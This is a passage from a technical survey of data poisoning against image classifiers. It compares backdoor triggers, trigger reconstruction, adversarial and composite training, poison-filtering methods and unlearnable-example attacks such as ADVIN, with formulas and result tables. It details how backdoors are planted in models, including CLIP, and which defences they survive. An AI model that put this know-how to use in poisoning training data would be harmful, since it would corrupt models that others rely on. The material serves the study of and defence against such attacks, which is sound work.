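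They tested this on eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks for each on random subsets of the data. Removing the most suspicious 10% or 20% of the images raised accuracy on triggered images from 11–76% to 83–85%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The assumption failed at first for one attack that poisoned 5% of the data, because random halves of the dataset still held so many poisons that one more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Smaller subsets solved the problem, but 100,000 training runs require far more compute than CutMix, which adds almost none.

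### Rebuilding the trigger from a suspect model

A defender who already has a suspect model can use it to narrow down the guess. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, first identify the class c that a backdoor seems to favour, then search for a small pattern that pushes clean images into that class:

minimise over m and p the average of L(f(x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m), c) + λ‖m‖₁

Here f is the suspect model, p is the pattern, and m is a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the last term keeps the mask small. Arazzi and Nocera stamp the resulting pattern on clean images, keep the true labels, and train a small add-on to the model on these images and on unaltered ones. The model learns to ignore the pattern, as it does with random noise patches, but here it trains on one well-chosen pattern.

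The repair depends on finding the right class, which Arazzi and Nocera look for with two separate tests. The tests agreed on 70% of 89 backdoored models, and when they agreed, they were right 98% of the time. The repair also depends on the shape of the trigger. A large, diffuse mask suggests that the real trigger covers the whole image, so in that case they retrain the model briefly on clean images instead of reconstructing the trigger.

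*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies a similar repair to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Against one attack, retraining on images with the rebuilt trigger reduced attack success from 98.5% to 7.6%, while accuracy fell from 81.8% to 81.4%. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) also repairs CLIP models with rebuilt triggers, using them to locate the backdoor in the weights and subtract it.

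Other defenders use triggers they create or already know. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes PDB, a defence that plants a harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's. In *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense*, Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2025) train a detector to recognise triggers and objects separately, so that it can screen a dataset before a model is trained on it. A detector trained on a square patch that appears only on stop signs can still flag the patch on a yield sign. But it may miss a kind of trigger that was not in its training data, much as training on noise failed to protect against the logo.

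Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, repaired backdoored models until the original trigger no longer worked, then found different patterns that still produced the attacker's label. They argue that a backdoor is a region in the model's internal representation that many patterns can reach. The new patterns alone don't establish this, because they were computed separately for each image with a gradient-based search, which can also fool ordinary networks that have no backdoor. The researchers therefore checked whether the new patterns shifted the internal representation in the same direction as the original trigger. If they are right, a defender who trains against a single rebuilt patch may leave the model vulnerable to other patterns, even if the patch matches the original trigger.

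## Ordinary adversarial training against backdoors

Unlike training on simulated patches, ordinary adversarial training doesn't require the defender to guess what the trigger looks like. The defender perturbs each training image in whatever way most raises the loss and keeps the label. A network that has learned to give the same answer when its input changes might also ignore a trigger. Two groups tested this and got results that seem to conflict. The first found that adversarial training makes backdoors more effective, and the second found that it can almost eliminate them.

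### A more effective backdoor

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. Their attacker stamped a sticker in the bottom right corner of images from a single class and left the labels correct. The sticker measured 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 21 by 21 on ImageNet, and the poison fraction was 5%. The attack was deliberately weak. Unlike earlier clean-label attackers, this one did not use a second network to make its trigger easier to learn. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the defender trained against perturbations of up to 8/255.

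| Dataset | Attack success, normal training | Attack success, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

In return for resistance to test-time attacks, the defender got a stronger backdoor and, on the two photographic datasets, far lower clean accuracy.

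Few real attackers could poison half of a CIFAR-10 class, but adversarial training increased the backdoor's success rate even more with fewer poisons. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the sticker succeeded 15.2% of the time on the normally trained network and 88.9% on the adversarially trained one. With 5% poisoned, adversarial training raised the success rate of a single-pixel trigger from 31.1% to 69.8%.

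Weng and colleagues also report that two filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, stopped working. On CIFAR-10, about 50% of the images the filters discarded were poisons when the poison fraction was 5%, about 10% when it was 1%, and about 5% when it was 0.5%. A filter that discarded images of the attacked class at random would get the same shares. Adversarial training isn't necessarily the cause, however. The normally trained networks used for comparison were attacked with mislabelled poisons, so both the training and the attack differed.

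### Conspicuous features

Weng and colleagues attribute the effect to the features that the two kinds of network rely on. They drew saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel of an image influences the prediction. On an ImageNet picture, the adversarially trained network depended more on shapes that a person would recognise. A normally trained network can also use faint patterns that predict the class well. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, because the simulated attacker can erase or reverse them within the ε budget, so the network has to rely on conspicuous features. A sticker is so conspicuous that a change of 8/255 per pixel can't hide it, and the attacker who poisoned the data has paired it with one label.

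Two of their results fit this explanation poorly. One trigger only set the blue channel to zero in a small region, which they consider a fragile, pixel-level feature, yet adversarial training raised its success on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. In another test, they trained a network normally but added layers that remove noise from its internal representations. The sticker's success rose from 64.1% to 99.6%, even though the network became no more robust to test-time attack, where its accuracy stayed at 0%.

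Reviewers for NeurIPS 2020, where the paper appeared, raised similar doubts in their published comments. One called the explanation too weak because it rested on an example image. Another asked for networks with intermediate robustness, since a trade-off should show up as a curve and the paper compared only the two ends. A third accepted that the effect was real but objected to the claim of "breaking" the filters, since the attacker does nothing to get around them.

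According to the NeurIPS summary of the reviews, "trade-off" may not be the right description. The summary suggests the narrower claim that robust networks use different features and therefore learn clean-label triggers more easily. A general trade-off would make any adversarially trained network easier to backdoor. If the cause is the choice of features, the result should depend on the trigger, and a trigger faint enough for the simulated attacker to erase should become less effective.

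### Pixel changes and spatial distortions

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the size and kind of perturbation. Their first attack was again a clean-label patch, a 3-by-3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. As ε rose to 12/255, the patch became more effective, as Weng and colleagues had found, reaching a 100% success rate while clean accuracy fell to about 80%. At 16/255, the success rate dropped to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Gao and colleagues don't explain why the success rate drops so suddenly.

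Spatial distortion worked much better. The simulated attacker moves pixels instead of changing their values, bending the image slightly in whatever way most raises the loss. With a small budget of 0.025, the patch succeeded 3.0% of the time and clean accuracy was 84.2%.

Gao and colleagues suggest that bending the image destroys the patch, and some arithmetic shows why this is plausible. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, as they usually do in such software, a budget of 0.025 lets a point move by 0.4 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The software fills in values between pixels by averaging. Suppose a black square of the checkerboard, with value 0, has a white neighbour with value 255. A shift of 0.4 pixels towards the neighbour gives

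0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 255 = 102

which is more than six times the change that a budget of 16/255 allows. In a smooth part of a photograph, where neighbouring pixels might differ by 10, the same shift changes a value by only 4. A slight distortion therefore does heavy damage to a fine, high-contrast pattern and little to most of the picture. By the same reasoning, a patch of one flat colour should lose only its edges, and the patches in these experiments were mostly checkerboards.

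The results were reversed for a trigger spread over the whole image. In the blended attack, the attacker mixes a faint picture of Hello Kitty into each poisoned image and changes the label. Training against pixel changes of 4/255 cut the attack success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, with clean accuracy at 87.2%. Training against spatial distortion reduced it only to about 80%, because a large cartoon face is still recognisable after being bent by a fraction of a pixel. A third type of trigger, WaNet, which warps the image smoothly, failed against both defences.

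Random perturbations were much less effective than computed ones. Random perturbations that lowered clean accuracy to 83.7%, about the same as with computed ones, left the patch with a 45.0% success rate. The likely reason is that the simulated attacker finds the trigger without being given it. If a picture of a cat carries a trigger and the label "dog", the trigger is the main evidence for that label, so the change that most raises the loss damages the trigger, while a random change does so only sometimes.

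### Composite adversarial training

To cover both kinds of trigger, Gao and colleagues combined the two perturbations in a method they call composite adversarial training. For each batch, the program searches for the spatial distortion that most raises the loss and applies it. It then does the same with small pixel changes to the distorted images and updates the network on the result, using the labels as given.

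They tested seven variants of four attacks, with spatial distortions of up to 0.025 and pixel changes of up to 2/255.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, composite training | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, composite training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 2.4% | 94.4% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.9% | 5.5% | 75.9% | 56.2% |

With composite training, no attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded more than 6% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a blended pattern of random noise still succeeded 22.9% of the time. The protection is broad but reduces accuracy on clean images. The defended CIFAR-10 network misclassified 18.4% of them, compared with 5.6% without the defense. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a trained model using a clean one, averaged 7.8% attack success on CIFAR-10 at 88.2% accuracy. Unlike composite training, it requires some clean data.

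In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues recovered some accuracy by mixing each computed perturbation with a random one. A mixture that was 90% computed raised clean accuracy by one or two points and barely changed the protection. In most cases, the protection was gone when the computed share fell to 60%.

In the journal version, composite training greatly reduced the attack success rate but didn't remove the backdoor when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the data with mislabelled patches. Attacks that used faint stripes across the whole image as the trigger also kept a success rate above 10% with composite training. Gao and colleagues also tested CutMix, the augmentation that had worked best as a simulated patch attack. It weakened clean-label patch attacks but did poorly when the attacker changed the labels.

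### An adaptive attack that was weak to begin with

In the 2022 version, Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker uses gradient matching to compute small changes to 1% of the training images. As in the hidden-trigger attack, the trigger never appears in the training data. The attacker adversarially trains the surrogate model too, and retrains it several times while computing the changes.

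The attack succeeded only 2.5% to 2.8% of the time against a network adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255, whether the attacker could change pixels by 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. But it was also weak against undefended networks, where it succeeded 1.7%, 25.1% and 48.7% of the time at those three budgets. At the smallest budget, the defence had no effective attack to stop. Gao and colleagues suspect that the attacker's optimisation problem was too hard to solve well, which would be a limitation of their search rather than evidence for the defence.

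They ran the attack only against training on pixel changes, not against composite training. In their own experiments, stamping a plain checkerboard on the training images beat that pixel-change defence more effectively than this attack did. An attacker who knows the defender's method gains more by choosing a suitable trigger than by hiding the trigger from the training data. For composite training, the obvious candidates are triggers that survive both a slight bend and a slight change in brightness, such as a large block of one colour. The journal version reports no adaptive attack.

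### How far the two studies agree

The two studies agree where their experiments overlap. Weng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks against pixel changes of 8/255 and mostly attacked them with patches, and Gao and colleagues also found that patches became more effective in that range. They disagree about how far the result extends. Gao and colleagues call the earlier findings incomplete because they leave out larger pixel changes, other types of perturbation and most whole-image triggers.

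An independent test supports this reading. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) tested ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 against seven attacks. On CIFAR-10, four attacks, most of which used fixed patches, succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. The other three, which spread their triggers faintly over the whole image, succeeded between 3.4% and 7.6% of the time. Results on traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet were similar.

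Weng and colleagues also tried a watermark laid over the image, and adversarial training raised the attack's success rate from 84.2% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.4% to 46.8% on ImageNet. Yet adversarial training nearly eliminated the blended Hello Kitty attack, whose trigger is also a kind of watermark. The strength of the pattern may explain the difference, since a bold enough watermark is as conspicuous as a sticker. In the journal version, adversarial training with pixel changes of 8/255 nearly stopped the blended attack at opacities up to 15% but only weakened it at 20%.

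The evidence supports the narrower claim from the NeurIPS reviews better than it supports a general trade-off. Adversarial training weakens triggers that the simulated attacker can damage within its budget, but it can strengthen other triggers by removing the faint features that would have competed with them.

### Spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), a theoretical paper, makes the role of the permitted changes precise. It shows that whether a backdoor is possible depends on memorization capacity, which is the largest number of separate regions where real data never occurs that a type of model can label in any combination while still labelling all real data correctly.

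The two-weight model from the earlier example chooses class 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. Suppose that in real data x₂ is always 0, x₁ lies between −2 and 2, and the class is 1 whenever x₁ is positive. Then w₁ = 1 classifies everything correctly whatever the value of w₂, so an attacker can use w₂ for a backdoor. If the trigger sets x₂ to 1 and w₂ is 3, every triggered input has a sum of at least −2 + 3 = 1 and goes to class 1, while clean inputs are unaffected. With w₂ = −3, every triggered input would go to class 0. The model can therefore memorise at least one irrelevant region on top of its real task. In general, if the data of a linear classifier with d weights varies in only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s.

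Manoj and Blum proved that, in their setting, a backdoor attack is possible if the capacity for regions the attacker's triggers can reach is at least one, and impossible if it is zero. They also found that the number of poisons the attacker needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. An attack on a large enough dataset can therefore succeed with a poison fraction close to zero, so a defence tested at 1% may face far smaller fractions in practice.

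Their second main result is that adversarial training can reveal poisoned data. In the example, the attacker adds the point (−2, 1) with the false label 1. If the defender's simulated attacker may also set x₂ to 1, it will turn the clean point (−2, 0), with the correct label 0, into (−2, 1). The same input now has two labels, so every choice of weights gets one of them wrong, and with enough poisons the training loss stays high however long the defender trains. The defender therefore knows to inspect the data when the loss stays high, and that the network resists every trigger in the permitted set when the loss is low.

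The guarantee holds only if the defender knows a set of changes that includes the trigger and never alters an image's true class. The defender must also be able to find the parameters with the lowest possible worst-case loss, which nobody can do for a deep network. Finally, the poisons must be mislabelled, because a clean-label poison produces no contradiction. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Weng and colleagues' sticker attack, which was clean-label and far outside their budget of 8/255.

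Manoj and Blum tried the procedure on MNIST with varying fractions of mislabelled poisoned examples. The adversarial training loss rose with the fraction poisoned, and the networks that reached a low training loss also had a low adversarial loss on test data. They left open how well this works for deep learning in general.

### Adversarial attacks as a poison detector

Manoj and Blum also proved that, under similar assumptions, training a backdoor-resistant classifier and filtering out enough of the poisoned examples are nearly equivalent problems, since solving either one yields a solution to the other. Two later defences use simulated test-time attacks to filter the data.

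Adversarial training is weak against patches, so Zhao and Wressnegger's defence filters out patched images beforehand. They train a network normally on all the data, including the poisoned images, then attack every training image with five steps and a budget of 2/255. This changes the network's prediction on most clean images but not on patched ones, because the network associates the patch so strongly with the attacker's label. They discard the images whose predictions don't change and train a new network adversarially on the rest. On CIFAR-10, the filter reduced the share of checkerboard-style poisons from 10% to 0.13%. It left nearly all the blended poisons in place, but adversarial training is effective against those. The average success rate of the seven attacks was 3.0%, compared with 59.2% for adversarial training alone, and clean accuracy was almost the same at 82.9%.

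Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the computation of adversarial training altogether. When they attacked the training images of a backdoored network, the poisoned images needed more attack steps than clean ones before the network's prediction changed. When the prediction for a poisoned image did change, the new one was the image's true label at least 40% of the time, presumably because the perturbation had disabled the trigger and left the rest of the picture intact.

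Their defence uses both observations. It ranks the training images by the number of steps needed, treats the top 20% as suspect, replaces their labels with the network's predictions after the attack, and retrains. If clean accuracy drops, too many of the suspect images are clean, so the program lowers the share by two percentage points and repeats the process. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 99.7% to 0.3%. Clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 85.3%, a far smaller loss than composite training causes.

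The two groups disagree about which poisons resist attack. Yin and colleagues' ranking caught 97% of the blended poisons, a type that Zhao and Wressnegger found no harder to attack than clean images. Both used the same network type, dataset and poison fraction. Yin and colleagues trained without the usual random crops and flips because these weaken backdoors, so their network may have learned a stronger association between the blended trigger and its label. If so, their filter might catch fewer poisons in ordinary training.

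Yin and colleagues report no test against an informed attacker, who could easily start by lowering the poison fraction, since the attacker chooses it. When they lowered it to 1%, the backdoor was weaker, the poisons were harder to tell from clean images, and the attacks succeeded more often against the defence.

### Other ways to activate the same backdoor

All of these results measure how often the attacker's original trigger works, but the alternative patterns that Abad and colleagues found can still produce the attacker's label after a repair. They tried two repair methods on CIFAR-10, including neural attention distillation. Afterward, the original triggers succeeded 8% to 21% of the time, close to chance in most cases, while the alternative patterns succeeded 63% to 87% of the time.

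To find these patterns, they took the average difference d between the network's internal representations of triggered and clean images, and searched for small pixel changes that maximise

−L(f(x), y′) + β φ(x) · d

where y′ is the attacker's label and φ(x) is the internal representation of the changed image x. The first term pushes the network towards the attacker's label. The second, weighted by β, pushes the representation in the direction in which the original trigger moved it.

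They report no such search on networks without a backdoor, so it is unclear how much of the 63% to 87% is due to the backdoor. An ordinary targeted attack, without the second term, did nearly as well on many of the backdoored networks.

*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adversarial examples of a backdoored network have internal features similar to those of triggered images. If this were true of adversarial examples in general, untargeted attacks, which only try to cause a mistake, should often produce the backdoor's target label. But Abad and colleagues found that this label was among the least common results. An untargeted attack takes the shortest way out of the correct class, and the backdoor is usually further away. Adversarial training with untargeted attacks may therefore seldom push clean images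 towards the backdoor. A simulated attacker that aimed for each wrong label in turn might reach it more often.

Retraining on the new patterns with correct labels didn't help much either. After Abad and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks on patterns with a budget of 8/255, fresh patterns still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three of the four backdoors. They computed the patterns once and then retrained. Ordinary adversarial training computes new perturbations as the network changes, which should make it harder to find a replacement pattern within the same budget. But they tested only repairs to finished models, not networks that had been through adversarial training. With a budget of 8/255, Zhao and Wressnegger could still make their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks misclassify more than half of all test images.

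## Adversarial training against poisons that lower overall accuracy

Ordinary adversarial training has a firmer theoretical basis against availability poisoning than against backdoors. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved that if the defender trains against perturbations at least as large as the attacker's, the adversarial training loss is an upper bound on the loss on clean data. In their experiments, adversarial training recovered most of the accuracy lost to poisoning. Researchers later designed poisons specifically for adversarially trained networks, and some of these lower accuracy even when the defender trains against perturbations the same size as the attacker's.

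Availability poisoning takes far more tampering than a targeted attack. In most of these experiments, the attacker alters every training image and leaves the labels correct. An outsider could rarely do that, so much of the research is about data owners who want to publish images without letting others train on them, for example to keep their photographs out of facial recognition systems. Researchers call the altered images unlearnable examples. Here the "attacker" is the owner of the images, and the "defender" is whoever trains on them without permission.

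If every image is poisoned, filtering out the poisoned images leaves nothing to train on. A defender can also detect availability poisoning from accuracy figures only by testing on clean images. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) added a different faint random pattern to each class of CIFAR-10. The trained network scored 100% on held-out images with the same patterns but 10.5% on clean images, about the same as guessing.

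### The bound on clean loss

Let x be an original image with correct label y, and let x′ be its poisoned version, which differs from x by at most ε. For any parameters θ,

average of L(θ, x, y) ≤ average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x′ + δ, y) ]

The left side is the ordinary loss on the clean data. The right side is the loss that adversarial training minimises when it runs on the poisoned data. The proof takes three steps:

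1. The attacker moved x by at most ε to get x′, so moving x′ back by the same amount gives x again.
2. The simulated attacker searches every image within ε of x′, and x is one of them. The highest loss in that region is therefore at least the loss on x.
3. This is true of every image, so it is also true of the average.

For example, suppose the attacker raises a pixel value from 100 to 108. A defender with a budget of 8 trains against every value from 100 to 116, which includes the original. A defender with a budget of 4 covers only 104 to 112, which excludes the original, so the bound no longer holds.

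The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker computed the poisons or how many images the attacker altered, since an unaltered image is within ε of itself. It also works for any measure of distance between images, but it requires the labels to be correct.

The bound in the theorem can be large. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% for every input has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on both clean and perturbed images, so it satisfies the inequality despite being useless. The defender also has to find the true maximum, which projected gradient descent only approximates. Tao and colleagues state the theorem for the data distribution, so to apply it to a real test set, the defender has to assume that low worst-case loss on the training images carries over to new ones.

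### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Tao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simple model in which the accuracies can be calculated exactly. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, x₀, and 10,000 weak ones. All the features vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The strong feature averages +1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, while each weak feature averages only +0.01 or −0.01. The best classifier for clean data weights each feature by its average and chooses the class by the sign of

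x₀ + 0.01 (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀₀)

For an input from class +1, the strong feature contributes 1 to this sum on average. The weak features together contribute 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is also 1. The sum therefore averages 2, with a standard deviation of √2, and is positive 92% of the time.

An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can shift every weak feature in the training data against each example's label, so that the feature's average in class +1 becomes −0.01. The best classifier for the poisoned data has the same weights as before, except that those on the weak features are flipped to negative. On clean inputs from class +1, the weak features then subtract 1 from the sum on average, so the sum averages 0 and accuracy is 50%. The classifier's accuracy on poisoned data is 92%. With 40,000 weak features, its accuracy on clean data would be 9%, which is worse than guessing.

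Suppose the defender trains against perturbations of 0.02. A weight of size w on a weak feature adds at most 0.01w to the score on average, but the simulated attacker can take away 0.02w. The best weight is therefore zero, and the classifier uses only the strong feature. Its score averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, so its accuracy on clean data is 84%, however many weak features there are. Adversarial training on clean data would have produced the same classifier, so the defence, not the poison, causes the drop from 92% to 84%.

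The attacker can also strengthen the weak features, raising their average from 0.01 to 0.03. A model trained the ordinary way then relies on them too heavily and reaches 90% accuracy. Adversarial training corrects for most of the exaggeration and reaches 92%. Strengthening features does little harm here, but it matters more when the defender also wants protection at test time.

### Results on CIFAR-10

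Tao and colleagues tested six attacks that altered all the training images. The attacks and the adversarial training each had a budget of 8/255. Four of the attacks used an ordinarily trained network to compute changes that pushed images either towards another class or further into their own, using either a separate change for each image or one shared pattern per class. The simplest attack added a random pattern for each class. The most elaborate, an earlier method called L2C, trained a second network to generate the poisons. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

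| Poison | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| L2C | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |
| Towards another class, per image | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Towards own class, per image | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| Towards another class, shared pattern | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| Towards own class, shared pattern | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
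| Random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

Adversarial training kept accuracy between 83% and 87%, compared with 85.2% on clean data, so the poisons did almost no harm beyond the accuracy loss that adversarial training usually causes. Two poisoned datasets gave slightly higher accuracy than the clean one, but each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Random noise of the same size hardly helped, so the protection comes from computing the perturbations rather than choosing them at random.

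The random patterns took six seconds to prepare and did more damage to ordinary training than L2C, which took more than five days. The network apparently learned the patterns instead of the animals and vehicles, though these were still plainly visible.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, examined what a network learns from images pushed towards another class. If the attacker alters dog pictures so that a network classifies them as cats, but keeps the label "dog", the victim network learns to associate those cat-like features with dogs and then classifies real cats as dogs. The strongest version of their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 6.3%. When they relabelled the poisoned images with the classes that the attacker's network predicted, accuracy rose to 75.7%, so the images still contain useful information but have the wrong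 labels. A defender can't correct the labels this way without a network trained on the clean data.

Adversarial training kept accuracy much higher than other defences did against these poisons. With all the images altered by up to 8/255, accuracy was 83.0% with adversarial training, 24.6% with differentially private training, 15.9% with mixup and 10.1% with CutMix. CutMix had been the best simulation of a patch trigger, but these poisons cover the whole image, so most of the pattern survives the cutting and pasting.

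The attackers in all these tests prepared their poisons on ordinary networks. The theorem also covers informed attackers, but it guarantees only that the clean loss will not exceed the worst-case loss, however high that is.

### Choosing the defender's ε

According to the theorem, the defender's ε should be at least as large as the attacker's, but a smaller one often gives better accuracy. Tao and colleagues varied the defender's budget against an attacker with a budget of 0.5, both measured by the length of the whole change to an image (the ℓ2 norm). The best budget was about 0.4 against the shared patterns, 0.25 against poisons computed for each image, and 0.1 against random patterns. Zhu and colleagues found the same for changes limited per pixel. Their attacker had a budget of 8/255 and used error-minimising poisons, which make images so easy to classify that a model learns little from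 them. They trained without random crops and flips.

| Defender's ε | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 2/255 | 10.1% |
| 3/255 | 18.6% |
| 4/255 | 69.9% |
| 6/255 | 76.5% |
| 8/255 | 72.1% |
| 12/255 | 67.2% |

The theorem's guarantee covers the worst possible poison, but a particular poison works only as long as its pattern is easier to learn than the real content of the images. The simulated attacker only has to disturb the pattern enough for the network to use the real content instead, which doesn't require restoring the original image. Once ε is large enough for that, raising it further makes every image harder to learn and lowers accuracy. The defender's best choice is therefore the smallest ε that disturbs the pattern enough, though a guess slightly below it can lower accuracy far more than a guess that is too high. In the table, reducing ε from 4/255 to 3/255 lowers accuracy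 by 51 points, while raising it from 6/255 to 12/255 lowers accuracy by nine.

Zhu and colleagues also asked how small the defender's budget can be before the attacker is certain to win. They studied when a linear classifier, one of the simplest models, can classify every poisoned image correctly. On clean CIFAR-10, it classified only 46.5% of the training images correctly, but with random patterns of size 8/255 added, it classified 49,963 of the 50,000 correctly. Deep networks tend to learn such simple patterns first, so they probably learn little else from such a dataset.

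They proved that if an attacker can make a dataset linearly separable with a budget of a, an attacker with a budget of a + ε can keep it separable when the defender trains with a budget of ε. The extra ε makes up for whatever the simulated attacker can remove. On CIFAR-10, a is around 8/255, which suggests that an attacker with 16/255 can beat a defender with 8/255. It may also explain why a defender with 6/255 does well against an attacker with 8/255, since only a 2/255 pattern is left. This explanation is incomplete, because a strong shortcut remains even with a budget of 2/255, where error-minimising poisons let a linear classifier get 93% of the images right.

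A second theorem says that a poison budget of four times the defender's is enough, which matches the failure at 2/255 in the table. But its proof requires

e^(−dε²/8) + e^(−d/50) ≤ 1/(2NC)

where d is the number of values in an image, N the number of images and C the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, N is 50,000 and C is 10, so the condition holds only if the defender's ε is at least about 48/255. The experiment agrees with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't apply to budgets as small as those in the experiment.

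The defender also has to simulate the same kind of change the poisons make. Tao and colleagues used a dataset in which each image has a handwritten digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 car or truck in the other. The digit always matches the vehicle, so a network can ignore the vehicle. When the researchers put random digits in the test images, an ordinary network's accuracy dropped to 49%. Adversarial training with an equal budget for every pixel raised this only to 52%. Allowing the simulated attacker to change the digit freely but not the vehicle raised it to 91%. That choice required knowing which half of the image was misleading, which a defender facing real poisons wouldn't know.

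### The price on clean data

Adversarial training at 8/255 lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points. The drop can be much larger on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.1% to 47.9% for a 50-layer network, which more than doubles the number of mistakes, though they don't give the defender's ε. That drop occurs with no poisoned images, and they expect poisoning to make it larger. The defence can still be worthwhile if the alternative is a useless model. Their own poisons, applied to all ImageNet images with a budget of 8/255, reduced a smaller network's accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%.

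But few defenders will face a dataset in which every image is poisoned. Fowl and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on a mix of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images, again with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 85.3% with 90% of the images poisoned. With half of them poisoned it was 92.2%, close to the 92.5% from training on the clean half alone. The poisoned images were of little use for training, but they did little to harm what the network learned from the clean ones. With even 5,000 clean images among 45,000 poisoned ones, a defender can therefore do about as well with ordinary training as with adversarial training on a fully poisoned set.

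Defenders benefit from first checking whether most of the data is poisoned. Zhu and colleagues propose doing this by training a two-layer network, which fit 57% of the training images on clean CIFAR-10 and at least 97% on six kinds of poisoned data. A related test, which adds a large constant to every pixel to obscure the real content, still detected poisoning when 60% of the images were poisoned. Both tests apply to a whole dataset, so they don't identify which images to remove.

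The same researchers also designed a defence that needs less computation. They adversarially train the two-layer network, use it to compute one perturbation for each image, and then train the full network on the perturbed images with strong random crops and colour changes. The simulated attack runs on the small network, so computing the perturbations is more than three times faster. Against error-minimising poisons at 8/255, accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 84.0% for adversarial training. Against poisons that maximise the loss, which an attacker who knew about this defence would presumably choose, it was only 61.2%, compared with 84.8% for adversarial training.

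### Poisons made with robust features

The obvious next move for an attacker is to prepare the poisons on an adversarially trained surrogate model. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, start from error-minimising poisons and add the defender's simulated attacker to the calculation:

minimise over θ the average of [ the minimum over ‖u‖ ≤ ε₁ of ( the maximum over ‖a‖ ≤ ε₂ of L(θ, x + u + a, y) ) ]

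Here u is the poison, a is the perturbation the defender adds during training, and ε₁ and ε₂ are their respective budgets. The attacker looks for a poison that keeps the loss low even after the defender has tried to raise it. An early version stopped working when the defender used routine crops and flips, so Fu and colleagues also average over random transformations of the image.

They point out that this can succeed only if the attacker's budget ε₁ is larger than the defender's budget ε₂. Otherwise the defender can cancel the poison by choosing the perturbation a = −u, so the worst-case loss is at least the loss on the original image, which is the same bound on clean loss as before. The defender can therefore respond to a larger attack budget by raising ε. When Zhu and colleagues tested these poisons on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 25.3% with no defence and 81.1% with the best form of adversarial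 training.

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, gave the attacker a much larger budget. Their method, ADVIN, pushes every image of one class towards the next class in a fixed order, such as all dogs towards frogs. It computes the changes on a surrogate model, alternating between improving the poisons and adversarially training the surrogate to label the poisoned dogs "frog". The resulting patterns use features that survive adversarial training. Giving all images of a class the same target is essential, because pushing each image towards a random class had little effect.

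The attacker altered all the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 32/255, and the defender trained against changes of up to 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 56.5%, and accuracy under a test-time attack fell from 51.7% to 0.6%. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker with four times the defender's budget, so these results don't contradict it. Wang and colleagues also varied the defender's budget.

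| Defender's ε | Accuracy after training on clean data | Accuracy after training on ADVIN data |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.6% | 18.1% |
| 4/255 | 90.2% | 22.2% |
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 56.5% |
| 16/255 | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| 32/255 | 34.5% | 32.5% |

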